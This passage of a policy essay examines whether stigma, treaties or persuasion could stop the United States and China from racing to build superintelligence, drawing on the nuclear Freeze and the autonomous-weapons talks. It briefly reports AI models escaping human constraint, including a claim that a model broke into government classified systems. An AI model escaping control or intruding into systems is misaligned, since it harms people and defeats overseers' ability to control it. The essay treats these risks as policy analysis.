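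The complaint is stronger against the Sanders bill than it was against Forsberg's two-sided proposal. The bill would pause American development immediately and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, so the United States would stop before China had promised anything. Campaigners who admire the Freeze for being bilateral have a reason to want a different bill. ControlAI's position is closer to Forsberg's, because it wants to prevent anyone anywhere from building superintelligence. Sobel's bill would also bind its own country first, although Britain has much less of a lead to lose than the United States.

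Voters in 1982 could support a nuclear freeze without giving up anything they used, whereas many voters now use AI. The Freeze also had a single demand, while Irreplaceable has three, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. Only the slowdown concerns catastrophic risk. A wider list of demands attracts nurses and climate activists who might not march against superintelligence, but it also lets politicians satisfy part of the coalition with cheaper electricity or better protection for children.

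The AI campaigns have drawn far fewer people than the nuclear Freeze did. Freeze supporters filled Central Park just over two years after Forsberg made her proposal. A year after FLI's statement, no AI protest of known size had drawn more than a few hundred people. But the AI campaigners have more support from insiders. Senior people in the industry say under their own names that they agree about the danger, and Irreplaceable quotes two current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI as witnesses, whereas few weapons designers did as much for the Freeze.

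### The stage the norm has reached

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms develop, the proposed norm against superintelligence is in the emergence stage. It has committed advocates with organisations behind them, draft laws and some respected supporters. No government has yet adopted it, and the British and Canadian lawmakers who support ControlAI cannot commit their countries to it.

A weaker norm, against building AI that its makers cannot control, may be closer to being established. Hardly anyone now defends building such AI, and the companies that may be doing so justify their work by pointing to their rivals, which suggests that they recognise the norm. But each company can believe it is following this norm, whereas campaigners want one that a company would break simply by continuing its work.

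## Could stigma restrain a government that refuses limits on AI?

A national law could stop AI companies from using their domestic rivals as an excuse, but it would not bind a foreign government. The hardest case for stigma is a state that will not sign a treaty, believes its security depends on advanced AI, and can develop it in secret or leave the work to companies. Many people in Washington see China this way. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

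### Where governments stood in late 2026

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common tests for models and better disclosure of incidents.

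President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help to address the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared the warnings to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He preferred a voluntary accord, which the leaders of six American technology companies signed around the start of October (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

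Chinese leaders sound more willing to cooperate, but they don't want to slow down either. President Xi Jinping says AI must stay under human control. But when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). An industry analyst quoted in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

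At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to the White House account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House now lists "Lead the World in SI" among its top priorities on pages such as *ICYMI* (2026). This usage is awkward for campaigners, who want the word to name something disgraceful. If it comes to mean AI in general, a call to ban superintelligence will sound like a call to ban all AI, including chatbots.

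Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump opposed global regulation and Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's own record of the meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026)).

That week *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* republished the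 passage on 27 November, so the wording was probably deliberate. But Qing Yuan proposes gradual international cooperation, not a halt, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

### Which pressures reach both capitals

Unlike American voters, Chinese citizens cannot vote out leaders who ignore their unease about AI. Many of them also find doomsday warnings remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The Chinese leadership does fear unrest. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and put political security first, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off disorder. Lee points out that Chen's answer was tighter Party control over information, not slower development. Public anger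 in China might therefore bring more censorship without affecting research on superintelligence.

Allies have some influence in Washington, as they did when Eisenhower and Dulles worried about European opinion of the bomb. But NATO members such as Finland and Norway also depend on American protection, which limits how hard they can push. China has few formal allies, though it courts developing countries and has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Those countries are unlikely to shame Beijing for building AI. Their main complaint, as Qing Yuan presents it, is that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital.

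Suppliers could do more than voters or allies to restrain such a government. TSMC makes its most advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States already uses this dependence against China, and it tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). But this is coercion by a competitor, and it gives Chinese officials a reason to think that talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. Nobody can do the same to the United States, since Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence.

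The remaining way to influence a government is through what its own officials believe, and this is possible in both countries. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industrial policy, describes a precedent in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). For years China resisted foreign pressure to cut its emissions, and some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to stop the country from developing. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects of climate change on China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and other changes were already threatening the country's food supply. Chan argues that Chinese leaders came to see the problem as their own, and by 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan.

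The case of clean energy in China suggests that persuasion works better than stigma, because foreign blame had mostly produced suspicion. But the parallel with AI is imperfect, because clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gave it a huge export industry. A government that gave up superintelligence would get no comparable reward.

Chinese officials show signs of taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points to a 2025 national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Lee finds that the Chinese specialists who worry most about losing control of AI have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and sees little evidence that anyone in the armed forces favours restraint. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, regulators enforce rules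 selectively and follow the Party's mandates. Persuading them would therefore not be enough without persuading the Party's top leaders.

American officials have also responded more to evidence of danger than to shame. In the spring of 2026, the head of the National Security Agency said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An executive order later set up voluntary reviews of new models.

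### The argument that no state gains

Stigma might be unnecessary if officials understood the danger. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which cannot copy themselves, improve themselves or resist being shut down. A government that builds a superintelligence it cannot control has only created a new threat to itself, whereas a bomb would have given it a weapon. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban.

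In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), makes the same argument and adds a way to enforce the ban. Very few companies make chips, and the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible to satellites. Treaty members could therefore watch one another, and use sanctions and export controls against a country that stayed outside. He admits that Washington has very little interest in such cooperation. He also expects the opportunity to pass, perhaps within a few years, as better algorithms and chips reduce the resources needed. He does not mention that satellites can show a data centre but not what its owners are training there.

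Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a country would reject a ban only if it misunderstood the threat. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die. They concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the true odds are nothing like that. As a last resort, they would have the treaty's members use military force.

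Americans have made a version of this case to their own legislators. Beall (2025) described the race to a House committee as one of "humanity against time and our own creation".

The argument depends on whether leaders believe superintelligence can be controlled. As a simple model, suppose that whoever builds it first decides the outcome. A leader values winning at 1, a rival's victory at −1, a catastrophe from loss of control at −100, and a world where nobody builds it at 0. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the builder keeps control, which is the same for either side. Building first is then worth *p* − 100(1 − *p*), and letting the rival build is worth −*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

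If *p* is zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, building first and letting the rival build are both worth −100, so the leader gains nothing by racing. At any higher *p*, building first is worth 2*p* more than letting the rival build. But the leader would prefer that nobody built it unless *p* is above about 99 per cent. The reckless government, with *p* at 95 per cent, values building first at −4.05, letting the rival build at −5.95, and a ban that everyone obeys at 0. It should want the ban, but it will race if it expects the rival to cheat.

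The case for a treaty is therefore stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares make it, because governments do not have to agree that superintelligence means certain death. But shared interest alone does not stop the race. Between the two extremes, each side needs confidence that the other is complying, so inspection matters more than fear or shame. The result also depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they value it at −10, the 95 per cent government will build no matter what its rival does.

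Stigma can be added to the model as a penalty for building. To stop the 95 per cent government from racing a rival that it expects to build, the penalty would have to exceed 1.9, almost twice the value of winning, and it is hard to imagine stigma being that strong. It could matter more to a very confident leader whose rival was holding back. With *p* at 99.5 per cent, building is worth only about 0.5, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

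The American and Chinese governments both seem confident. Trump expects victory to reduce the danger. According to *The Straits Times*, Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Lee says Trump and Xi did not agree to slow anything down. *Qiushi*'s warning is the best evidence that Chinese views could change. Force would not be a credible last resort, because the two countries most likely to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons.

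### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are the closest test so far. Powerful governments value them for security, private companies build much of the technology, and campaigners have tried to stigmatize them. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Governments began discussing the weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they had used to ban blinding lasers in 1995.

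The campaign has won wide support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia against. By November 2026 about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, as did Guterres, the pope and the Red Cross (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). But each of the convention's 128 members has a veto.

Before that month's conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, and some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, after talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Swiss chairman called the result a significant achievement.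 Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's former head, called it "pushing the can down the road", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

Military work continued throughout. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about fully autonomous weapons. Activists say armed drones that choose their own targets have already appeared in a few conflicts.

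The campaign may have had more influence on what governments feel able to say. No major power publicly argues that machines should kill without any human responsibility. On 20 November, hours before the Geneva talks ended, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The United States thus endorsed much of the campaigners' principle while resisting a duty to follow it. The Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since November 2012, before the campaign began, so activists can't take all the credit for the principle.

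Some observers and former officials now suggest negotiating outside the convention, as supporters of the nuclear ban did, but the states building most of the weapons would probably stay away.

This record is discouraging for a campaign against superintelligence, but Browne's argument hardly applies to autonomous drones. An army that deploys one gains an advantage, and if the drone fails the damage is usually limited. The argument could apply to superintelligence if leaders came to believe it.

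### Is there a line to condemn?

"Human involvement" is a less clear line than Schelling's "no nuclear weapons", because it covers both a soldier who has two seconds to veto a computer's choice of target and one who spends an hour studying that choice.

Superintelligence is a worse candidate for stigma because people may not know that a system has crossed the line until it has been running for some time. In Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, an excerpt from a China Daily interview, the interviewee describes human-level AI as a tool and superintelligence as something like a living being that people could not fully understand. Browne makes nearly the same distinction between an instrument and an agent. This distinction explains the fear of superintelligence well, but an inspector could not measure it.

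A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, and a round number can serve as a focal point if everyone adopts it. But crossing it would not in itself harm anyone, and as algorithms improve, developers could build the same dangerous system while staying below it. Each revision would invite another argument about where to set the limit.

Aguirre's organisation, FLI, wants to halt recursive self-improvement. That target is closer to the danger, but companies already use AI to help with AI research, so FLI would have to draw a line somewhere between assistance and full automation. Developers also feel no shame about approaching that line. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

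Qing Yuan doubts that governments will agree easily, because their values differ and the technology keeps changing. Their clearest agreement so far came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A violation would be easy to describe and almost impossible to defend, though it might be hard to detect. But the rule is narrow and does nothing to stop a company from training a more powerful model.

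The new incident channel could help establish a broader norm. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If the two governments agreed to always report an AI system escaping its developer's control, other countries could condemn a government that hid such an escape, even if it had signed no limit on building AI.
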